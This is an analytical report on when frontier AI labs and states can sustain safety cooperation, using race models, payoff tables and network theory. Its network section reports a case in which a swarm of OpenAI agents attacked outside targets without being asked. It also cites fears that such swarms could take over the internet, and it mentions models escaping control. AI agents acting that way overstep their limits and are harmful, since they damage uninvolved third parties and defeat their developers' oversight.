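# Network structure and the payoffs of safety cooperation among frontier AI developers

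## The safety problem that competing developers share

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the states that build or direct such models. They compete for customers, staff, investment and national advantage, and each gains by moving faster than its rivals. They also share a danger, because a model that escapes its developer's control, or that helps someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, can harm every other developer and many people who have nothing to do with AI. Safety cooperation means slowing down or spending money to reduce a danger that rivals also face. To study when such cooperation can last, researchers use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and network science, the study of how the pattern of connections among players affects what they do.

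Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Only Anthropic loses that time, but if the next Claude model turns out less dangerous as a result, Anthropic's rivals and the public are safer too.

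Each lab can apply the same reasoning to every other lab. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes companies and countries as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Slowing down became a practical question in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that development needs to slow, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

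### The players

Few developers work at the frontier. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier leaders in the United States against a changing group of dozens in China. Estimates of the gap between the two countries vary and change quickly. In September, Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

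Restraint is harder when developers are in a close race. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that close frontrunners each expect to gain more by not returning a rival's restraint, so each has less reason to expect restraint from the other.

The American and Chinese governments are players in two ways. A government acts as a developer when it builds or directs frontier AI itself, and it can also restrain a lab. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Treating a lab or a state as one player with one set of aims is a simplification. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, for example, asked for something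 their own companies had not arranged.

### What safety cooperation can consist of

The simplest form of safety cooperation is to go slower. A lab can delay a training run, as Anthropic did, or hold back a finished model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A lab can also keep using all its computing power but for different work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give an example in which research on new capabilities falls from 66% of a lab's computing to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a conditional pause, in which one lab stops training first and resumes if the others don't follow, but he also says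 that companies rarely act on the ambiguous evidence such a condition requires.

Other forms of cooperation require developers to give up privacy or money more than time. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access so that they can check whether the company keeps its promises. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements and shared protocols for reporting incidents. Labs can publish safety methods for rivals to copy. States can agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, to require tests before release, or, hardest of all, to limit how fast models build their own successors. Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) discusses the most extreme of these schemes, in which the United States and China would let each other see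 all their AI research.

Some of these measures are much riskier than others for a lab to take alone. A lab loses little by publishing a safety technique, even if no other lab publishes one in return, but it may lose its place at the frontier if it stops training for a year. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, now makes a similar distinction. The first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) issued a third version, which separates the safeguards it will pursue whatever others do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's main justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that a company slowing by itself would fall behind.

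### Three games

Game theory formalizes this problem using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. Suppose two labs each choose between restraint and racing, with the following illustrative payoffs, where a higher number is better for the lab in the first column.

| Lab's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a stag hunt |
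|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Restraint | 3 | 3 |
| Restraint | Racing | 0 | 0 |
| Racing | Restraint | 5 | 2 |
| Racing | Racing | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab gets a higher payoff by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both labs therefore race, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

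The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The only payoff in the table that has changed is the one for racing past a restrained rival, which is now 2, perhaps because the resulting accident would destroy most of what the winner had gained. A lab now does best to show restraint if its rival does, but still does best to race if its rival races. The game therefore has two equilibria, and each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

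Askell and colleagues put a condition on that expectation. Let *p* be the probability that a lab assigns to its rival's restraint, and let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* be the four payoffs in the order of the table. Restraint is the better bet when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, this becomes 3*p* > 4*p* + 1, which no probability satisfies, so more trust doesn't help. With the stag hunt numbers, it becomes 3*p* > *p* + 1, so a lab should hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If holding back alone were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the required probability would fall from one half to one third. Askell and colleagues derive from the formula five factors that favor cooperation: more trust, a larger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from unreturned restraint, a smaller gain from exploiting a restrained rival, and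 a worse result when everybody races.

They add that meeting the same rival repeatedly can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt, because the threat of retaliation lowers the gain from betrayal. Very rapid progress would have the opposite effect, since a lab that expects to pull decisively ahead has little future retaliation to fear. They also acknowledge that the two-choice table leaves out important details, including that restraint comes in degrees, that a lab may neglect safety without deciding to, and that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement.

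To model more than two players, theorists often use a public goods game. In one example, four players have 20 tokens each, and each decides how many to pay into a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whether they paid or not. Each token paid in becomes 1.6 tokens, so every player receives 0.4. The group as a whole gains 0.6 tokens, but the player who paid loses 0.6.

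If all four contribute their 20 tokens, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and each ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the pool of 60 grows to 96. The three contributors then end with 24 each, while the fourth ends with 44, its 24-token share plus the 20 it kept. Contributing nothing is the best choice whatever the others do, so in the only Nash equilibrium nobody contributes and everyone ends with 20.

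The temptation to withhold tokens depends on the number of players. With multiplier *r* and *n* players, a token returns *r*/*n* to its giver, and the dilemma exists only while *r* lies between 1 and *n*. Two players with the same multiplier would get back 0.8 of each token they gave and lose only 0.2. A handful of labs may therefore have more reason to contribute to safety than a crowd would, provided that the total benefit of each contribution stays as large when fewer labs share it. Another difference between the game and AI is that tokens add up, so one player's generosity can make up for another's neglect. If a catastrophe starts at the least careful lab, the other labs' care does not make up for that lab's neglect.

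Amodei disputes the premise that a lab gains so little from its own contribution to safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he accepts that a commercial "race to the bottom" is real but describes a "race to the top" that counteracts it. Candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. If he is right, a token in the game would return more than 0.4 to the lab that contributes it and would lead other labs to contribute too. Some evidence supports this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy. But a written framework is easy to copy, so the episode gives little reason to expect that rivals would match a delay of months.

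### Four networks among the same players

A network consists of players and the links between them, some of which run in only one direction. A player's degree is the number of other players it is linked to, and a hub is a player with far more links than most. If five labs all compete with one another, each has degree four and there is no hub. If a government can restrain each of the five labs, but the labs cannot restrain one another, the government is a hub of degree five and each lab has degree one.

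Four networks are easily confused in discussions of AI competition. The competition network links developers who gain at one another's expense. The observation network links a player to those whose conduct it can see, the sanction network to those whose payoffs it can reduce, and the danger network to those whom its accidents or misused models could harm.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI all compete with one another, so their competition network is a full triangle, but they cannot observe one another equally well. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that in July 2026 Moonshot publicly posted the weights of its Kimi K3 model and that the American and British governments jointly assessed it. OpenAI and Anthropic can examine Kimi K3 as closely as they like, but Moonshot cannot do the same to Claude, whose weights Anthropic is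 working to guard better. Even published weights reveal only a finished model, so a rival cannot learn anything certain from them about the training run now under way, which is what an agreement on pace would cover.

In the sanction network, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has authority over the other. The American government has power over both and, through export controls, weaker power over Moonshot. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies have also accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, a dispute about copying. The government can lower a developer's payoff, but nobody has tied that power to careless development, and a penalty that falls on careful and careless labs alike gives neither a reason to be careful.

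In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download, is not racing to build the most capable model, yet a danger link ran to it from OpenAI. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the danger network links every frontier developer to everyone.

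OpenAI and Moonshot are thus neighbours in the competition and danger networks, but the observation link between them runs in only one direction, and they have little ability to sanction each other directly. Many formal models use a single network, in which each player competes with, watches and punishes the same neighbours. Readers need to know which kind of neighbour a model describes before they can apply its finding that cooperation survives among neighbours to these labs.

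### What each kind of evidence can show

Theorems are the most exact evidence on the question. They prove that cooperation must spread, or must fail, in any population that meets stated conditions. But they cannot show that labs meet those conditions, which often include very large populations or players who copy successful neighbours without looking ahead.

Simulations relax some of those conditions. A researcher can place thousands of simulated players on a network with hubs, vary the size of the prize or the risk, and record how many end up choosing safety. The results depend on the rule the players use to change their behaviour, and a different rule can reverse them. Experiments use real people instead. They can isolate the effect of one change, such as adding the power to punish, because the experimenter controls everything else. But the subjects are mostly students playing for small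 sums, and an executive answerable to investors or a government facing a rival power may choose differently.

The conduct of labs and states is evidence about the actual players facing real stakes, but there are few cases and no comparison group, and outsiders know much of it only from company announcements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, but that companies do not yet make claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's six-week delay immediately raised this doubt, with one reader of StanislavKrym's post asking whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside would blow the whistle if such a public statement were a cover for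 racing ahead.

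## What a developer gains and loses by holding back

Whether competition in frontier AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much faster a lab moves when it neglects safety, how valuable it is to finish first, and how likely a disaster is. Several models of AI races calculate the payoffs of restraint from these quantities.

### The race game

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the race game, in which two developers compete to be the first to dominate some area of AI. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions (SAFE) or ignores them (UNSAFE). SAFE costs *c* per round. UNSAFE costs nothing and multiplies the developer's speed by *s*, so a developer who always plays SAFE finishes in *W* rounds and one who always plays UNSAFE finishes in *W*/*s*. In each round, the developers also share a product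 market worth *b* in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they tie.

In any round, someone may expose an UNSAFE developer's neglect, and customers then reject its products for that round. A disaster may also destroy everything the developer has earned. In the examples below, the disaster probability is for a developer that plays UNSAFE throughout.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives the average payoff per round for developers that never change their choice. Its simulations use *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *B* = 10,000. Suppose also that *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100 and the chance of exposure is one half. In each round, two SAFE labs each earn 2 from the market and spend 1 on safety. Each also receives half the prize, which averages 50 per round over 100 rounds, for a total of 51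 per round.

An UNSAFE lab racing a SAFE one finishes in about 67 rounds and wins the whole prize, worth 150 per round. Its speed would earn it another 2.4 from the market, but the risk of exposure lowers that to 1.2 on average, for a total of 151.2. The SAFE lab wins no prize. It earns 1.6 from the market when the UNSAFE lab is not exposed and 4 when it is, an average of 2.8, or 1.8 after the cost of safety. Two UNSAFE labs finish after 67 rounds and split the prize, so each gets 75 per round plus 1.5 from the market, for a total of 76.5.

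An UNSAFE lab keeps its earnings only if there is no disaster, so its payoffs shrink as the disaster probability rises.

| Lab's choice | Rival's choice | No risk | Disaster probability 0.1 | Disaster probability 0.5 | Disaster probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | 151.2 | 136.1 | 75.6 | 45.4 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | 76.5 | 68.9 | 38.3 | 23.0 |

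At a disaster probability of 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. UNSAFE yields a higher payoff whatever the rival does, yet both labs do better if both play SAFE (51 each) than if both play UNSAFE (38.3 each). At 0.7 it is a stag hunt, because playing UNSAFE against a SAFE rival yields 45.4, less than the 51 from also playing SAFE. At 0.1 the two labs face no dilemma. Both do better when both play UNSAFE, because they collect the same prize in fewer rounds and the risk is too small to cancel that gain. With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma begins at a disaster probability of about 0.33 and becomes a stag hunt at about 0.66.

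Restraint can still fail in a stag hunt. Under Askell and colleagues' trust condition, a lab facing a disaster probability of 0.7 should play SAFE only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too. If the probability is 0.9, the lab needs to be only 14% sure.

Han and colleagues used the same numbers to study a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever earns more. They also allowed a conditional strategy, which starts SAFE and then repeats the rival's last move. At a disaster probability of 0.75, 81% of the population ended up always UNSAFE, and at 0.9 almost none did. When the prize is much larger than the market, SAFE spreads only if the disaster probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 0.78 here, because SAFE has to earn more on average against the two kinds of opponent before others copy it. Per 100 rounds, a SAFE developer wins half a prize against a SAFE opponent and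 nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE developer wins *s* prizes against a SAFE opponent and *s*/2 against an UNSAFE one, multiplied by its chance of avoiding disaster.

Two labs that can talk to each other before choosing do not have to cross that threshold. At 0.75, where the copying population ends up mostly UNSAFE, mutual restraint is still an equilibrium for two forward-looking labs, and each needs to be only about 57% sure that the other will hold back. The population result is therefore too pessimistic for labs that have some reason to trust each other, but it is a fair guide if each lab imitates whichever rival is doing best.

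### Early and late races

The results so far are for an early race, in which the prize is close and worth far more per round than ordinary sales. In a late race, the prize is so distant that sales matter more. With *W* = 1,000,000 and the other numbers unchanged, half the prize adds only 0.005 per round to each SAFE lab's payoff. Two SAFE labs get about 1.0 each, and an UNSAFE lab facing a SAFE one gets about 1.2 if it avoids disaster. Playing SAFE is the better reply to a SAFE rival once the disaster probability passes about 17%. It is the better reply to an UNSAFE rival at any probability, because the SAFE lab gains the customers its rival loses when exposed.

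Exposure deters unsafe work much more in the late race than in the early one. In the late race, a lab gains by racing past a SAFE rival up to a disaster probability of 17%. If nobody ever exposed unsafe work, that threshold would be 58%. In the early race, moving from no exposure to certain exposure in every round lowers the threshold only from 66.5% to 66%, because an exposed lab loses a few units of sales but keeps its chance at a prize worth 150 per round. A public report that a lab has neglected safety would therefore do little to restrain it in an early race unless the report also put the prize at risk.

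Han and colleagues found a similar contrast for the conditional strategy. It helped keep UNSAFE rare in late races, even when exposure was unlikely, but not in early races, where a lab that starts fast wins before its rival's response can hurt it. They concluded that saying powerful AI is about to arrive might weaken safety, because developers who believe it will behave as if they were in an early race.

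Han concludes in *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) that a regulator needs to know how long a race will last before deciding what to regulate. In late races, some risk-taking can benefit the developers as a group even though each prefers to be careful. With the numbers above, this happens at disaster probabilities between 17% and 33%. Han warns that penalising all fast development would stifle useful innovation.

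### When a disaster harms everyone

That warning depends on who bears the risk. In the race game, a disaster destroys only the gains of the developer that took the risk, so a SAFE lab keeps its 1.8 however much damage its rival's model does. The payoffs also leave out harm to anyone outside the race, such as a hospital that loses its computers to a runaway model. When mutual UNSAFE ranks above mutual SAFE at a disaster probability of 10%, that ranking reflects only the two developers' payoffs.

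Suppose instead that the risk is shared, so that a disaster destroys both developers' gains, and that a second UNSAFE developer adds no further danger. A developer whose rival plays UNSAFE can then earn 1.8 by playing SAFE or 76.5 by playing UNSAFE, and it loses either amount if the disaster happens. UNSAFE is therefore the better reply unless disaster is certain. Under private risk, SAFE becomes the better reply once the probability of disaster exceeds about 98%.

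Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this reasoning to the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. In the model, one of two developers deploys AGI first. If the AGI is unsafe, both suffer the same loss, so the loss doesn't affect whether a developer prefers to lead or follow. Suppose that deployment costs 10, that the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and that the follower gets nothing. A developer then prefers to lead if the prize is worth more than 10/0.8 = 12.5, however large the loss from a catastrophe.

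Deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is much higher. If a catastrophe costs 100, the prize has to exceed (10 + 0.2 × 100)/0.8 = 37.5, and if it costs 1,000, the prize has to exceed 262.5. For any prize between 12.5 and this higher threshold, a developer deploys even though it expects to lose. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from attacking can preserve the peace, so a more destructive war raises the gain needed to justify a first strike.

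A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has another reason to hurry. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, and the developer puts its own chance of success at 80% but its rival's at 70%, deploying first seems to reduce its expected loss by 10. That reduction covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer should deploy even if the prize is worth nothing. Tan finds the belief that one is safer than one's rivals in the public reasoning of Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. It may be true of one of them, but it cannot be true of all three.

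Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other deploys. Tan notes this when contrasting the model with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), in which two countries choose in advance whether to speed up. That paper finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived losses from accelerating exceed the advantage of being first. The prospect of a large shared loss can give a lab reason to keep an agreement that its rival is also keeping, but not to stop while its rival carries on.

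An essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out when this happens. If neither side builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), both get zero. A side that builds it alone gains the value of winning if the AI turns out safe and suffers the loss from doom if it doesn't. Building alone stops being worthwhile when the probability of doom exceeds

value of winning / (value of winning + loss from doom).

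The game becomes a stag hunt at a 10% probability of doom if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% probability if doom is 99 times as bad. This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise describe the race between states as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and conclude that cooperation is achievable.

Whether a second racer adds to the risk of disaster matters as much as the size of the loss. In another version of the race game, the probability of disaster is only 10%, and in a disaster every developer loses its gains and a further 1,000. If two UNSAFE labs are no more dangerous than one, the game is a stag hunt. If each independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the combined probability is 19% and the payoffs change as follows.

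| Lab's choice | Rival's choice | Second racer adds no danger | Second racer adds its own danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | SAFE | 51 | 51 |
| SAFE | UNSAFE | −98.4 | −98.4 |
| UNSAFE | SAFE | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| UNSAFE | UNSAFE | −31.2 | −128.0 |

When each racer adds danger, SAFE is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither lab needs to trust the other. The essay's author likewise says in a comment that pausing can become the only equilibrium if a loser's AI can also cause doom. The assumption that only the winner matters fits a race in which the first superintelligence prevents all others, but it fits poorly with escaped agents or models that help make weapons, because a lab in third place can cause either harm.

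### The price of a month's delay

Labs can also slow down by degrees. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models labs that each choose how much of their computing to spend on capability research. The model covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, but it postpones the rewards and may let a rival arrive first.

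Gan asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it, and calls this amount the hurdle. Danger here means cumulative hazard, the monthly chances of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For a racing lab the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future rewards. The contest sensitivity *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value.

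If all *N* labs wait a month under a common rule, each lab's chance of winning the prize stays the same. Each loses only *r* and benefits from all the danger that the delay removes, so waiting is worthwhile if that benefit exceeds *r*. A lab that waits alone also loses *r* but removes only one *N*th of that danger, so the delay has to be *N* times as effective to make up for that loss. Waiting alone also improves its rivals' chances of winning, and the rest of the formula reflects this.

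With three labs, Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half. A racing lab's hurdle is then about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from discounting, 0.5 from what Gan calls the hazard externality (each lab counts only its share of the danger), and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule the hurdle is 0.25%, about one thirty-third as high.

| Situation in Gan's model | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
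|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The racing figures are mostly assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the contest sensitivity so that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing on research. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 points of the hurdle that this speed requires, and the model attributes the rest to the contest. The calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but doesn't measure its actual strength.

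It is also hard to say how much of the extra danger comes from the contest, because the answer depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's result. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two shares average 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private reason to hurry, including the prize.

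If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, no value of contest sensitivity fits the assumed race, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past 50%. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, but those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the model's figure. Anyone who accepts the researchers' estimate even for a full-speed takeoff would have to explain the race without the prize.

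If every lab immediately published every capability finding, labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear the full danger that its own work created. Real publication falls well short of this. Gan cites delays before release, private research and the benefit to foreign rivals as obstacles.

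### More labs in the race

Adding a lab raises the hurdle because each lab's share of the danger gets smaller and each has one more rival to take the prize from. If the winner's prize is three times what each lab is worth anyway, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may respond by racing less hard, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

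Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, but they divide a fixed pool of resources among firms, whereas in Gan's model each new lab brings its own computing. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and the risk from AGI rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Asked why, Dziuda answered, "Because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). As in Tan's model, a firm that drops out would still suffer any catastrophe.

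The effect of limits on computing also depends on the critical number. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when the number of firms is below the critical number, extra resources also let each firm spend more on safety. Taking resources away could then make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

Researchers have expected more competitors to mean more danger since the first formal model of an AI race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives each team a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and lets it choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its safety level. Each team also feels some enmity *e* towards the others, where 0 means it doesn't mind who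 wins and 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that number is 1 or more. Here *μ* is how much capability matters and *e* is the enmity between teams. With both set to 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case removes the danger. More teams make the race safer in only one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

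Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing rivals' capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams and the same numbers, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when everyone's capability is public, because the leader can see how close the runner-up is and cuts safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for any agreement that relies on mutual inspection, since an inspector who checks a lab's promises may also learn how capable the lab is. However, Gan reports that in a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

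### Players who disagree about the danger

Since the game changes with the risk, two developers who estimate the risk differently may be playing different games. Suppose one lab in the race game puts the probability of disaster at 0.5 and its rival puts it at 0.7. The first lab sees a prisoner's dilemma and plays UNSAFE. The second sees a stag hunt and would hold back if the first did too, but if it knows what the first lab believes, it expects that lab to race and so races as well.

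Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a similar problem for two states that are considering a moratorium on superintelligence. One state, the frontrunner, is ahead of the other, the laggard. Each either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its work fully safe. In the formulas a pausing state can still win, but with lower odds against a racing rival. A safe win is worth 1. Let *C* be the cost of a catastrophe on that scale, *A* the winner's advantage over a safe loser, *q* the chance that the rival wins if both make the same choice, and *σ* the uncertainty about who would win. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

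*C* ≥ (*A*/0.15)(1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*))*q* − 1,

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

*C* ≥ (0.85*A*/0.15)(*e*^(0.15/*σ*) − 1)*q* − 1.

In both formulas, *e* is the constant 2.72 (rounded). For two evenly matched states with *A* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each state pauses whatever the other does. A state may prefer to pause alone, even though both share the risk, because it still has an 18% chance of winning and its win would be safe. If it races too, the winner is certain to be a state that cut corners.

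When one side has a clear lead, the two sides pause at different values of *C*. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it pauses once *C* passes about 1.4, whatever the follower does. The follower keeps racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6, above which both pause. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. An agreement may therefore have to offer more to the state that is behind, since the leader already has its own reasons to slow down.

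Roussel and colleagues assume that both states assign the same harm to a catastrophe, and they leave differing beliefs to later work. Under their formulas, if one of two evenly matched states puts the harm at 1 and the other at 5, the less worried state races. The other then does better to race too, although it would have kept to a mutual pause. A stable moratorium would require convincing the less worried government that a catastrophe would be more harmful than it believes. Raising the other government's estimate would change nothing until it exceeded 8.9.

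Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing warnings by scientists, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. This evidence shows that more people take the danger seriously, but not that the leaders of either the United States or China would put the cost of a catastrophe at several times the value of winning, as the thresholds require.

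### When the winner does not take everything

All these models reward the first to finish, but AI markets may not work that way. Three American labs now share the frontier, and customers can switch when a rival releases a better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gains. Tan instead assumes that the first AGI would give its owner military and economic dominance and leave the follower with almost nothing. Today's market is better evidence about the commercial prize than about the military one, so the objection is stronger for labs than for states.

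Restraint becomes considerably easier if the slower lab still receives a share of the prize. In the race game, if that share is 40%, the risk is shared and the disaster probability is 0.5, racing past a SAFE rival earns 45.6, less than the 51 from mutual restraint. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt. In the example based on Tan's model, a 40% share for the follower is just enough to eliminate the suicide region when a catastrophe means a loss of 100. Developers could create such a share by agreement, for example through the windfall clauses Tan discusses, which would commit a winner to sharing its gains.

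Gan's model already allows for a market in which being first helps a lab but doesn't guarantee it the prize. At the fitted sensitivity, a lab a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. Making the contest half as sensitive to a lead cuts the share of computing used for research from 50% to 8% and lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 29, but the chance of catastrophe is still 49%. Even with no reward for speed, it is 12%, twice the figure under a common rule, because each lab still ignores the danger its speed creates for the others.

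## How networks can sustain cooperation in theory

In most of the race models above, every developer competes with every other. Cooperation can do better when each player deals with only a few others. Cooperators can then group together and earn more from one another than defectors earn at the edge of the group. If players copy their successful neighbours, cooperation spreads. Researchers call this network reciprocity.

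The theory usually starts from the donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator incurs a cost *c* to give each neighbour a larger benefit *b*. A defector incurs no cost and gives no benefit. Suppose five players all interact with one another, *b* is 5, *c* is 1 and three of them cooperate. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives payoff formulas for such a mixed population, under which a cooperator averages 1.5 per interaction and a defector 3.75. Players who copy whoever earns most therefore end up defecting.

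### Clusters of cooperators

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May placed simulated players on a square grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma only with its neighbours and made the same move against all of them. After each round, every player copied the move of its highest-scoring neighbour if that neighbour had outscored it. Cooperators survived by forming clusters, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) recount in *Promotion of cooperation on networks*. Inside a cluster they earned more than the defectors along its border.

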